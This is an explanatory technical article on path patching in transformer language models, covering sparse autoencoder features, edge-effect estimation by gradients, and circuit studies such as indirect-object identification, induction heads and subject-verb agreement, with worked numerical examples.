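# Path patching between features, and measuring how features relate to one another

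## What is a feature, and what does path patching measure?

Path patching is a method for finding the routes by which information travels through a neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state from another input, lets the replacement act only along a chosen route, and records how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks turn inputs into outputs step by step. Researchers at Redwood Research introduced it in 2022 for the large built-in parts of language models. Later work applies it to features, which are much finer units that seem to represent single concepts, such as "the subject is plural". This raises the questions of how far causal claims about features can be trusted, and whether a list of active features captures everything the network uses or the distances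 and angles between features matter too.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector of numbers computed at one place in the network for one input.

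*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in the way path patching relies on. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A layer near the top can therefore use the output of a layer near the bottom directly. This gives "route" a definite meaning in a transformer, because one can multiply the network out into a sum of paths from input to output, some of which skip most of the layers.

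Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier position. The head then passes the values from the positions it attends to through another linear map and adds the result to the current position's stream. Information can therefore reach a head through its query, key or value, and an experiment on routes has to specify which of these it tests.

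A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It maps the stream's vector to a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back to the original length. Heads and MLP layers are the network's components.

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, but authors differ on which vectors qualify. In the strict sense, the word applies only where the architecture makes single coordinates special, as the nonlinear function inside an MLP layer does. This excludes the residual stream, because its axes could be rotated, and the surrounding weights rotated to match, without changing what the network computes. Other authors also call any coordinate of a layer's output a neuron. Comparisons between "neurons" and features depend on which definition a paper uses.

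### Why one neuron answers to several things

Many neurons inside an MLP layer respond to more than one recognisable property of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and knowing that one is active tells an observer very little about the input.

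One likely cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, including one trained to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function with a negative offset can cut off small amounts of interference. A space with many dimensions also has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

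A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training would favour a neuron that responds to two features.

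A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and they work with several at once. Most of this research assumes that each feature has a feature direction, a vector in activation space, and that the network represents several features together by adding their vectors, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. In practice, "feature" has come to mean one unit of a dictionary trained on a network's activations. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether such units are the network's own parts or only a convenient description after the fact.

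### The sparse autoencoder

The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

- x is the activation, for instance the output of an MLP layer at one token.
- vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one. It is also called the decoder vector, because the dictionary uses it to write the feature back into the activation.
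- fᵢ(x) is a number, the strength of feature i on this input. For most features it is zero.
- b is a constant vector, the same for every input.
- ε(x) is the error term, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The SAE's encoder computes the strengths. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the activation (after subtracting an offset), adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

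Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on 8 billion activations, and reported features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions.

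In those SAEs the error term accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activation. Bricken and colleagues left ε out of their version of the equation and used an "approximately equal" sign. Keeping ε makes the equation exact, which helps in causal experiments because adding all the terms back together leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The drawback is that some of that behaviour may depend on a term that nobody can interpret.

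### Activation patching

Finding that a feature or a head is active does not show that the network uses it. Activation patching tests for use. Take two inputs that differ in one respect, run the network on both, and then run it on the original input again with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. If m is a number computed from the output, the effect of the replacement is

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

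Here x is the original input, a is the activation under test, a′ is its value on the other input, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. IE stands for indirect effect, a term from the statistics of causal mediation. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with "The teacher" as the original input and "The teachers" as the other, and define m as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If replacing one activation raises m a lot, that activation carries much of the information about grammatical number. Each activation needs a separate run, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients when there are many thousands of features.

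Activation patching cannot show how an effect reached the output. Suppose a researcher patches a head in layer 8 of a twelve-layer network and the prediction changes. Every later component takes its input from the residual stream, which the patch has altered. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that the measured change combines the head's own contribution to the output with the effects of later components behaving differently in response. The same measurement can result from the head directly raising the logit of the right word or from it changing where a head in layer 9 attends.

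### Path patching between attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built path patching to separate these cases. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

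For each test sentence they made a counterpart with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no answer to find. They then chose a sender, a single attention head, and a set of receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of some later head or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. One measurement takes four runs:

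1. Run the model on the counterpart sentence and store every activation.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store every activation.
3. Run it on the original again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the counterpart. Freeze all other heads at their original values, but recompute the MLP layers and the layer norms (rescaling steps in front of each layer). Note what the receivers would now take in.
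4. Run it on the original a last time with the sender left alone. Insert the noted values at the receivers and recompute everything after them.

The effect of the path from sender to receivers is the change in logit difference in the last run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Freezing isolates the path, because otherwise the changed sender would alter some head in between, and that head would alter the receivers.

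The freezing covers only attention heads. MLP layers between sender and receiver still respond to the patch, and their responses count towards the result, so "direct" in this paper means "not by way of another attention head". For example, head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) influences a group of heads in layers 7 and 8, and the method treats this path as one step even though seven or eight MLP layers lie along it. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do the task when they knocked out all the later ones together. They left the role of MLPs to future work, some of which replaces MLP layers with transcoders, sparse models trained to imitate them.

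Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first patched each head's path to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. They named these name mover heads, because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these heads push the right name down. Next, they took the name movers' queries as receivers and found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Taking the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers led back to heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit, the part of the network they hold responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads.

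Replacing everything outside the circuit with average values lowered the logit difference by only 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance, a share called its faithfulness. This measure is easy to do well on, and a smaller circuit that leaves out several groups of heads came even closer to the full model, within 0.1. A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compare the two. They still agreed when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search chose heads to make them disagree, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

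Redundancy is part of the explanation. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name movers, took over the copying. Path patching to the logits does not detect this because it freezes those other heads. It measures what a head contributes while the rest of the network stays unchanged, so a head can have a large effect along a path and still be dispensable.

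Merullo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium and found a circuit with the same kinds of heads, though the head that demotes a name in that model demotes the wrong name instead of the right one. On a different task, naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same.

Another experiment in Wang and colleagues' paper shows why attention heads may be too coarse a unit. The S-inhibition heads transmit both which name was repeated and where it first appeared, so replacing a head's output replaces both signals. To separate them, the researchers went back to activation patching and wrote sentences in which only one of the two changed. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Reversing the name information lowered it only to 1.77, so position evidently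 matters more. But the researchers had to guess the two signals beforehand to write the sentences. If a dictionary gave each signal its own feature, a researcher could patch one and leave the other unchanged, without guessing the signals first.

### From one path to any set of paths

The general form of the method comes from another Redwood Research team, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Wang and colleagues disturb a path they suspect matters and check whether the output gets worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead disturb all the paths they believe do *not* matter and check that the output stays the same.

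To do this one must be able to change the input to a single path while leaving the others alone, and in an ordinary network the paths share their parts. The solution is to copy the graph of the computation until they no longer do. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each adding its output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times in this formula. Give each occurrence its own label:

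G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each path now has its own input. The input x₀ goes straight to the output, x₁ passes through f₀ only, x₂ through f₁ only, and x₃ through f₀ and then f₁. When all four inputs are the same x, the formula is equivalent to the original network.

A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. Paths on the list receive the reference input r, whose output the hypothesis is meant to explain. All other paths receive a counterfactual input c, such as another text drawn at random from the same data. To test whether f₁ does not use f₀'s output, one sets x₃ to c, keeps r everywhere else, and compares f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r with G(r). All paths not on the list share the same c. If each had a different one, layers that average several similar signals would receive blends that never occur in normal operation, and two paths that cancel out would wrongly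 look important.

The average gap between the patched output and the original is the average unexplained effect (AUE). The gap may be a difference in loss or a distance between two probability distributions. Dividing by the average total effect (ATE), which is the gap that appears when every path receives c, gives a percentage:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

A list of all paths scores 100%, and an empty list scores 0%. A bad hypothesis can score below zero if disturbing some of the paths changes the output more than disturbing all of them. In causal statistics, the patched output corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

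### Testing the textbook account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried path patching on an explanation, already accepted by many researchers, of how models continue repeated text. If "Nathan" has occurred earlier in a text and "N" appears again, the model predicts "athan". In that explanation, two attention heads produce the prediction. A previous-token head in an early layer records in the residual stream at "athan" that the token before it was "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "athan" and copy it.

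The model was a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers, which removes the ambiguity about "direct" paths. Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. The measured output was the loss on the actual next token in 100,000 stretches of web text. Zero on the scale corresponded to the claim that no path through the two induction heads matters, which gave an average loss difference of 0.702 per token.

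According to the standard account, an induction head's value should depend only on the token to be copied, and its query only on the current token, with both arriving directly through the residual stream. Its key should depend only on the previous-token head's output. The researchers tested each claim alone and then all three together.

| Claim tested | First version | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
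| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The combined figure is lowest because the combined test disturbs the unlisted paths into all three entrances at once, while the test of a single claim disturbs the paths into only one. A score under 30% is poor for an accepted explanation.

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Such a head passes on a transformed copy of the token at that position, which the induction heads could have learned to use alongside the original. The refined value and query claims therefore add eight paths, one from the relevant token through each of the eight first-layer heads. Both scores rose by more than 20 points. The refined key claim includes paths through any first-layer head from the token before the one to be copied, but excludes all earlier tokens. Its score hardly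 improved, which suggested that the earlier tokens carry useful information.

In the next round, the team let the query and key depend on up to three tokens, because some first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens and the model might match a longer stretch of text rather than one token. This raised the combined score from 48.6% to 55.2%. They then looked token by token at where the patched model did worse than the original, and found that the losses clustered on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the passage. They proposed that head 1.5 has a second behavior, which they call parroting, in which it copies words of a kind that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the paths this behavior would need raised the score to 73.5%.

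Even so, about a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, in a model far simpler than GPT-2. The measure is strict because it takes the absolute difference on every token, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that such errors can cancel in the faithfulness score of Wang and colleagues, which is a difference between two averages. The 87% and 73.5% reported for the two circuits are therefore not comparable.

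A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where a list of just over half of them scores perfectly even though the others vote too. The score also applies only to the texts tested, since paths that are inactive or cancel out on one collection of texts may matter on another.

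This formalism does not require the units to be heads. An attention layer can be treated as a set of heads only because its output can be rewritten as a sum. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that other rewrites are possible, such as splitting an activation into its projection onto some subspace and a remainder. Each part can then belong to its own paths. The SAE equation is the same kind of rewrite, with thousands of parts instead of two. Marks and colleagues use it to treat each feature strength fᵢ and the error term ε as separate nodes in the network's computation.

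## How is path patching done between two features?

Path patching between features uses the same four runs as path patching between attention heads, with one feature as the sender and another as the receiver. Unlike heads, features are not built-in parts of the network, so a researcher first has to write them into its computation. A dictionary also has thousands of features, so in practice researchers estimate most effects from gradients and measure only a few.

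### The exact procedure

Each feature strength and each error term at one token position is again a node. Let u be the strength of an upstream feature on the original input, and u′ its strength on a counterpart input that differs in one respect. Let d be the strength of a downstream feature and m the output measure, as in activation patching.

1. Run the network on both inputs and store all activations. Wherever there is a dictionary, write the activation as features plus error term.
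2. Run the network on the original input again with u changed to u′. This adds (u′ − u) times the feature's decoder vector to the activation. Hold every node between the two features at its original value, error terms included, so that the change can reach the downstream feature only directly.
3. Note the strength d* that the downstream feature now has.
4. Run the original input a last time with u left alone. Set the downstream feature to d*, keep the other features and the error term at that place at their original values, and recompute everything after them. The change in m is the effect of the edge from u to d.

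Marks and colleagues define the weight of an edge in this way. If M is the set of nodes between u and d, then

d* = d(x | do(u = u′, and w = w(x) for every node w in M))

effect of the edge = m(x | do(d = d*)) − m(x)

When there is no counterpart input, one sets u to zero instead of u′.

Which effects count as "direct" depends on where the dictionaries are. If there is a dictionary on the residual stream between the two features, holding all its features and its error term fixed also fixes the stream. Later layers read only the stream, so no change reaches the later feature. Marks and colleagues have a dictionary on the stream at every layer, so their edges link only close neighbours: the stream to an attention or MLP layer, that layer back to the stream, and the stream at one layer to the stream at the next. Longer routes appear as chains of edges. If a layer between the two features has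 no dictionary, the researcher has to choose between freezing its whole output and letting it respond, as Wang and colleagues did with MLP layers.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with only two coordinates, x and y. Upstream feature A has strength 2 and direction (1, 0), so it contributes (2, 0). A second feature contributes 0.5 along (0, 1). An MLP layer reads A and adds half of A's strength along (0, 1), which comes to 1. The stream is then (2, 1.5). Downstream feature B has the strength

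B = ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y − 0.5)

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here B = 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.9.

Now set A to 0. The change can reach B directly, through x, or by way of the MLP layer, through y.

| Routes that carry the change | x | y | Input to the ReLU | B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Direct route only | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
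| MLP route only | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −1.9 |

The separate effects add up to −2.0, but the joint effect is −1.9, because the two routes together push the ReLU's input to −0.1 and the ReLU outputs 0 instead. Neither route alone pushes the input below zero.

The gap is small only because the input ends just below zero. If the constant in B were −1.5 instead of −0.5, B would start at 0.9. The direct route alone would lower it by 0.9, the MLP route alone by 0.8, and both together by 0.9. The separate effects would then sum to 1.7, nearly twice the joint effect. A path's effect therefore depends on the state of the other paths, and path effects in a network with nonlinear functions need not sum to the total effect.

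If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of B, the edge from A to B has an effect on m of 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.6.

### Estimating node effects from gradients

Marks and colleagues also worked on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers. They used ready-made dictionaries, three per layer, each with 16,384 features. That makes about 1.3 million features at every token position, and 268 million possible pairs between any two dictionaries. Most features are off on a given token, but each dictionary still has roughly 100 active ones, so two dictionaries have about 10,000 pairs of active features at a single position. One run with an upstream feature changed can give d* for all downstream features at once, but the last step needs a separate run for each pair, and all these runs must be repeated for every example.

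Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. It multiplies the change in a node by the slope of m at the node's original value:

ÎE(a) = ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

The hat on IE marks an estimate. The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which m changes as a changes. A backward pass, the routine that also computes gradients in training, gives this gradient for every node at once. Estimating the effects of all nodes therefore takes only two forward passes (one for each input) and one backward pass.

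The drawback is that the estimate extends a straight line from the starting point. In the example, if B itself is the output, the slope for the total effect of A is 0.6 by the direct route plus 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the MLP layer, or 1.0 altogether. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives −2.0, but the true answer is −1.9, because the slope at the starting point doesn't reflect the corner in the ReLU further down. The error is worse in the opposite case, where a feature is off to begin with. The slope is then zero, so the estimate is zero even when the real patch would switch the feature on.

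Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the original value and the new one:

ÎE(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm at αa + (1 − α)a′, times (a′ − a)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. In the example, the slope is 1 when A is above 0.1 and 0 when A is below it. The average slope over the whole line is 0.95, which gives the true value, −1.9. With ten points, A takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The slope is 0 only at A = 0, so the average is 0.9 and the estimate is −1.8. Here the estimate is no more accurate than with one point, though the error has the opposite sign. More points would bring it closer to −1.9.

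Integrated gradients take more compute. Two nodes cannot share a run if one is downstream of the other, so the extra compute grows with the number of integration points and the depth of the network.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 sentences in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early-layer residual stream. Integrated gradients were much closer there, so they used them to score nodes.

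### The formula for an edge

The estimate for an edge has three factors:

ÎE(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_{u, stop(M)} d · (u′ − u)

From right to left, the three factors are the change in the upstream feature, the response of the downstream feature to it, and the response of the output to the downstream feature. The subscript stop(M) means that the middle gradient treats all nodes between u and d as constants. In software this is done with a stop-gradient, which keeps the backward pass from continuing through a given value. It plays the same role for the gradient as freezing does in the exact procedure. In the example the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × (−2) = −0.6, which is exact because the change along the direct route alone never reaches the ReLU's corner.

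An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, reached the direct effect by subtraction. Most edges in that version have nothing between their ends, so the plain gradient is enough. The exception is an edge from the residual stream at one layer to the stream at the next, because the attention and MLP layers offer a way round. For these edges, Marks and colleagues took the total gradient and removed the part that runs through each intermediate node w:

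ÎE(u → d) = ∇_d m · (∇_u d − Σ_w ∇_w d · ∇_u w) · (u′ − u)

In the example, the total gradient is 1.0 and the MLP layer accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of it, which leaves 0.6 for the direct route. The two formulas agree here. The subtraction works for Pythia because its attention and MLP layers run in parallel. In a model that runs them one after the other, the route through both layers would be counted in two terms and subtracted twice if each term used total gradients. Stop-gradients avoid this, and the version published in 2025 uses them for all edges.

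An edge weight describes the single step from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d, rather than a full path. Its factor ∇_d m includes every route from d to the output, so the weight combines all paths that begin with that step and gives little information about which of them matters.

The edge weight is also less well tested than a node score, because the comparison with exact effects covers only nodes. Its formula takes both gradients at the original values, without the averaging that improved the node scores. Each downstream feature has its own ReLU in the dictionary's encoder, so corners like the one in the example are common. If a downstream feature is off on the original input, the edge weight is zero, even if the patch would have turned the feature on. In the Gemma dictionaries, the encoder's function jumps from zero to a threshold value, and a gradient does not capture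 that jump.

### Keeping the error term in the computation

To get these gradients, Marks and colleagues replace each activation x in the forward pass with its SAE decomposition. This leaves the value of x unchanged, but makes the feature strengths fᵢ and the error term ε variables that the software can differentiate with respect to.

If the error term is computed as the activation minus its reconstruction, it needs a stop-gradient, which makes the backward pass treat it as a constant when computing the gradient for a feature. The full expression is reconstruction + (activation − reconstruction). Without the stop-gradient, a slight increase in a feature's strength raises the first term and lowers the bracketed term by the same amount, so the gradient for every feature is exactly zero.

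That remedy creates a second problem, because the error term does depend on what happened earlier in the network, and the stop-gradient cuts this dependence too. Marks and colleagues restore it with a pass-through gradient: on its way to earlier layers, the backward pass skips the dictionary and carries on as if the activation had never been split. The result matches two simple formulas that follow from the chain rule:

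∇_{fᵢ} m = ∇ₓm · vᵢ and ∇_ε m = ∇ₓm

The slope for a feature is the slope for the whole activation, measured along that feature's decoder vector. The attribution patching estimates for all of an activation's features, plus the estimate for its error term, therefore add up to the estimate for patching the whole activation. The exact effects may not add up in this way.

An error term is a vector with as many coordinates as the activation. If the downstream end of an edge is an error term, a naive calculation takes one backward pass per coordinate. Marks and colleagues use only two backward passes in total. They first compute the gradient of m with respect to the error term, then treat that gradient as a constant and differentiate its product with the error term.

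The Pythia dictionaries show why it is worth including the error terms. Replacing the residual stream at a single layer with its reconstruction, without the error term, raised the model's next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the increase was at most 0.05. With a dictionary at every layer and no error terms, these increases would accumulate, and the experimenter would be studying a degraded model.

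### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

A feature circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold in magnitude. Nodes and edges have separate thresholds. If all examples follow one template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at different positions as different nodes. For free text, they first add up the feature's effects over all positions.

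Their main test was subject-verb agreement, with four types of sentence:

| Type | Example | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

Each sentence has a counterpart in which only the number of the subject differs. To score a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value at that position and measure m again:

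faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. The test sentences were not the ones used to find the circuit. The test left out the first third of the circuit because early features tend to respond to particular words, which differ between the two sets of sentences.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. When the researchers used the same method to build circuits from neurons (coordinates of the same activations), they needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. A node can be an error term, which is a whole vector rather than one coordinate, so the comparison with neurons is disputable. Removing the residual stream's error terms from the circuits severely limited their performance, while removing only those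 of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. This fits the losses from reconstruction described above.

The researchers also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed performance on the task, even with all the error terms left in place. So the features in the circuit are necessary as well as sufficient for much of the behaviour.

To get a circuit that people could read in full, the team raised the threshold until few enough nodes were left to label by hand. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the relative clause. At the clause's last word, attention brings in the information about the subject, and features there promote matching verb forms. The circuit for agreement across a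 prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle the two constructions similarly. Gemma's circuit for the relative clause has 223 nodes and also a faithfulness of 0.21. It includes additional features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number.

The 86-node circuit that gives the readable account of the grammar explains only about a fifth (0.21) of the model's performance on the task, although fewer than 100 nodes are supposed to explain most of it. This may be partly because the higher figure is an average over all four sentence types, while the 86-node circuit is for one of the harder ones.

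The faithfulness score also doesn't test the edges, because it depends only on which nodes the experimenter ablates. The nodes inside the circuit still influence one another by every available route, including edges that fell below the threshold and were left out of the diagram. Two circuits with the same nodes and entirely different edges would get the same score. The only evidence for the edges in the diagram is the gradient formula. To test them, an experimenter would have to disturb every edge between features that is not in the diagram, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with attention heads.

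### Editing a classifier, and circuits for found behaviours

Another experiment tests the features by removing them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender as easily as profession. On a balanced set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

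The circuit behind the classifier had 67 features. The researchers read examples for each, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession (such as one for female-related words in biographies of women), and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. After they retrained the final linear step on the original, one-sided data, accuracy reached 93.1%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

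In Gemma-2-2B the edit alone helped less, raising accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining raised it to 95.0%, again matching the classifier trained on balanced data. The edit did not use the edges, but the results are good evidence that the node scores identify features the classifier depends on, and that people can label those features well enough to act on.

Edges matter more in the team's circuits for behaviours nobody had chosen in advance. To find these behaviours, the team grouped passages of text by Pythia-70M's internal activity when it predicted the next token, then computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group contains sequences that count upwards. Its circuit has general features that go from any number or letter to the next, and narrow ones that respond when a particular number, such as 3, has followed the same word before. Both feed a feature in the last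 layer that predicts 4 after text like "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Without the edges, the list of features would not show that the two mechanisms combine. Marks and colleagues say that how to evaluate these circuits is an open problem.

### Following one path back from the output

Since an edge weight covers one step, a route of several steps needs a product of gradients, one for each step. Observable propagation, a method from 2023, computes such a product along a chosen path, starting from the output, and needs no dictionary. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) begin with what they call an observable, a weighted sum of logits such as the logit of "she" minus that of "he". They write the weights as a vector n. If a layer turns its input x into Wx, then

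nᵀWx = (Wᵀn)ᵀx

so Wᵀn is a direction in the layer's input, and the observable is higher the further the input points along it. Repeating the step for each layer on the path gives a direction at the start of the path. For a path through two attention heads it is

(W_U W₂ W₁)ᵀ n

where W_U turns the final residual stream into logits, and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices by which the earlier and the later head transform the information they move.

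This is exact only for linear steps. For an MLP layer, Dunefsky and Cohan use its gradient at a chosen input, the same linear approximation as in attribution patching. They treat the attention pattern as fixed, so the method traces what a head copies but not how its attention pattern is computed.

Dunefsky and Cohan checked the method against path patching on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers. If the method works, a head with a long direction vector should have a large effect on the output. For "she" versus "he", path patching gave the largest effects to heads 17.14, 13.11 and 15.13, which were among the four heads with the longest vectors. The fourth, head 18.11, had the longest vector but no large effect under path patching. Dunefsky and Cohan suspect that the attention pattern is responsible, because a head that could pass on gender contributes little if it seldom attends to the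 name.

The two methods can also be used together. Path patching on a single pair of prompts singled out routes through heads 6.6 and 9.1 for a second observable, which compares stereotypically female occupations ("nurse", "teacher", "secretary") with stereotypically male ones ("programmer", "engineer", "doctor"). Observable propagation then gave the direction at the start of these routes, which had a cosine similarity of 0.966 (1 means parallel) with the direction for predicting "she" or "he" along a route through the same two heads. The model apparently uses one gender feature for both tasks. On 600 artificial prompts, the activation's dot product with the occupation direction explained 88% of the variance in the model's preference between the occupations.

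Dunefsky and Cohan also propose a number for how strongly two such directions go together, the coupling coefficient:

C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / |y₁|²

If activations are spread evenly in all directions, the coefficient is the expected dot product with y₂ for an activation whose dot product with y₁ is 1. Real activations aren't spread evenly, but the prediction was still fairly accurate. For three heads, the coefficients between the "she"/"he" direction and the "her"/"him" direction were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.75, and the slopes measured on about a million tokens were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.76.

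One reservation about SAEs concerns edges. A feature in a late layer may depend on many earlier features, each contributing a little. A threshold on edge weights would then remove most of its inputs, so the diagram would show only a few of the hundreds of connections the network uses.

### Fewer dictionaries in a larger model

The method of Marks and colleagues needs three dictionaries for every layer, so a model with 80 layers would need 240. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research training programme, uses four in total, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Everything that later layers use has to pass through this stream, so each dictionary receives all of it.

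The report also replaces the threshold on node scores with a switch for each feature. It trains all the switches together, with the aim of reproducing the full model's logit difference using as few features as possible. Scoring features one at a time fails when each of two features can compensate for the loss of the other, because both get low scores and the threshold drops both.

The report leaves error terms out of these circuits, both for readability and because they can make a poor dictionary look better than it is. A worse dictionary leaves more of the activation in its error term, which counts as a single node, so the resulting circuit can look smaller and just as faithful. Marks and colleagues had suggested a way to monitor this after noticing that error terms accounted for a smaller share of the total effect with better dictionaries.

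On all the tasks tested, the trained switches gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients for the same number of features. One circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. The difference between the methods was small for subject-verb agreement and large for predicting the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary. Integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance on the Python task.

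Because the method never measures the effect of single features, it might pick features that can do the task but that the model does not normally use. To check for this, the researchers took a 55-feature circuit for subject-verb agreement and ablated random sets of 14 features, both in the circuit and in the full model. The circuit and the full model mostly lost similar amounts of performance. This is only partly reassuring, because the GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues also passed with random sets but failed when a search picked the sets.

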